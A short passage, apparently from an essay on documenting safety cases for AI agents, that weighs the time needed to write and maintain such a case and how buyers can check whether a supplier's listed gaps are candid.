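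The case can also be short. The table above fits on a page, and scripts can update most of its evidence after each test. If the case takes five days to write and half a day a month to keep current, it will take 11 working days in the first year. That is reasonable for an agent that handles 200 reports a day but excessive for the web summariser.

The objection is still partly valid when a customer or insurer demands the document, because the supplier is then writing to satisfy them and has good reason to list few entries in the gaps column. A buyer can counter this by asking to see one failed test and what the supplier changed as a result, since a supplier with nothing to show probably hasn't tested very hard.
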